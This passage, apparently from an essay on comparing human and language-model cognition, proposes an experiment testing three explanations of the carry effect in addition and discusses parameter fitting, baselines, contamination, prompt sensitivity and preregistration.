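A β near 0 in both groups is weak evidence of a shared process, because β = 0 means perfect memory, and careful people and capable models will both end up near it whatever goes on inside them. The parameters are more informative where people and models fall short in different ways, as they do here. Reasoning reduced the models' losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people did, but none chose which buttons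 to press as well, although for one of them the difference could be due to chance.

The parameters also depend on the equations. An earlier version of the study defined β differently, letting the whole memory fade a little each round. Reasoning moved β towards 0 under that definition too, which is mildly reassuring. Researchers can guard against the problem by simulating players with known parameters and checking that the fitting procedure recovers them, but the parameters still only describe behaviour. The study found activity inside GPT-OSS-20B that tracks the predicted memory variable, but this correlation doesn't show that the network uses the variable.

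### An experiment on the carry effect

Suppose a model does worse on sums with a carry, as people do. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Limited working memory.** The solver has to hold the carry while it works on the next column, and sometimes loses it.
- **Imitation of human text.** People find carries awkward, their writing reflects this, and the model has learnt the pattern from them.
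- **An extra step.** A column with a carry needs one more operation, and every operation is a chance to go wrong.

The last reason applies to any solver that works column by column, but not to every solver. A program that looks up answers in a table has no trouble with carries, and the paths that Anthropic found in Claude don't include a carry.

The experiment uses matched pairs of sums with and without a carry and measures the effect as

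carry effect = ln(odds of a correct answer without a carry) − ln(odds with a carry)

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose a solver gets 95% of problems right without a carry and 90% with one, and a distraction lowers these to 90% and 80%. The carry effect doubles in percentage points, from 5 to 10, but barely changes in log odds, from 0.75 to 0.81, because the distraction cuts the odds of a correct answer by a similar factor in both cases. A researcher who picked the measure after seeing the data could report either result.

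In the first of four interventions, the solver does two sums at once, such as 47 + 25 and 36 + 18. It writes the units digit of the first answer, the units digit of the second, the tens digit of the first and then the tens digit of the second, with no other working. The solver has to retain the first carry while adding 6 and 8. People and models can both do this task, and both can see the digits throughout.

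The second intervention lets the solver write the carry down, either in the usual way or with an invented mark that the instructions explain. In the third, the researcher trains small networks from scratch on program-generated sums. The working is equally long for every column, and half the columns have a carry. In the fourth, the researcher sets sums in base nine, such as 45 + 34, and examines the wrong answers.

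| Intervention | Limited working memory | Imitation of human text | An extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sums at once | Effect grows | No change | No change |
| Carry written down | Effect shrinks with either mark | Effect shrinks only with the usual mark | Most of the effect remains |
| Training without human text | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
| Base nine, 45 + 34 | Usual error is 70 | Usual error is 79 | Usual error is 70 |

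The working-memory explanation is doubtful if doing two sums at once leaves the effect unchanged, or if writing the carry down doesn't help. A model might well show no change when doing two sums at once, since it can go back to the units column and work out the carry again. The extra-step explanation fails if the effect disappears once the carry is written down, because the solver still has to add the carry. The imitation explanation is hard to defend if networks trained without any human working show the effect and most of the large model's wrong answers in base nine are 70.

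The third row needs the same caution as Arithmetic-GPT. If the small networks show a carry effect, human text isn't necessary to produce one, but a large model could still have learnt its carry effect from text. If they don't show one, the reason may be that they are too different from the large model. Imitation also gives a weaker prediction in base nine for recent reasoning models, because they have probably read enough about other bases to imitate work in those too.

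People should do every part of the experiment except the training, which nobody can repeat with a child. Their results shouldn't be assumed in advance, since they could easily show a mixture of the working-memory and extra-step patterns. It would be evidence for a shared mechanism if the carry effect grew, shrank and produced the same wrong digits under the same conditions in people and in the model. If that happened, it would be worth using interchange interventions to look for the carry inside the network.

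Suppose doing two sums at once lowered accuracy to 90% without a carry and 70% with one, raising the effect of a carry from 0.75 to 1.35 log odds. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant change, the researcher would need a little over 1,000 sums in each of the four conditions, and more if answers from the same solver tend to be alike. If a model made no errors, she would have to use longer sums, or an open model whose probability for the correct digit she can read directly.

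### Controls for any of these designs

Simple baseline models show how much of a result needs explaining. Arithmetic-GPT reached 57.7% on gambles, but the same network with random parameters reached 33.1%. In the carry experiment, one baseline would be a program that only counts digits, and another would be a program that always adds in base ten. Neither program has anything like a working memory, so a pattern that either can reproduce is not evidence of working memory.

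New test problems matter because a model may have seen the old ones in training, but in arithmetic they can be scarce. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large model's training text has probably included all of them. Sums of ten-digit numbers, or sums in an unusual base, are much less likely to have appeared there.

A single prompt is not enough either. Zhu and colleagues also tested Llama 3, and its internal activity explained 54.0% of the variation in people's gambles when the problem was written in words but 38.6% when the same problem was written as a pair of sums. In the vehicle task, firmly telling models to match licence plates removed the harm done by written steps. An effect that appears under one wording and not another may still be real, but it depends partly on the wording, and researchers should test people with the same variations.

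Finally, researchers should record their predictions before they collect the data. Prystawski and Goodman's failed hypothesis is more convincing than many successful ones because readers can see that the result could have gone either way. For the carry experiment, researchers would need to fix the sums, prompts and measure in advance, along with the largest change in the carry effect that would count as no change. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show no change, since a small study will probably find one whether or not the effect changed.
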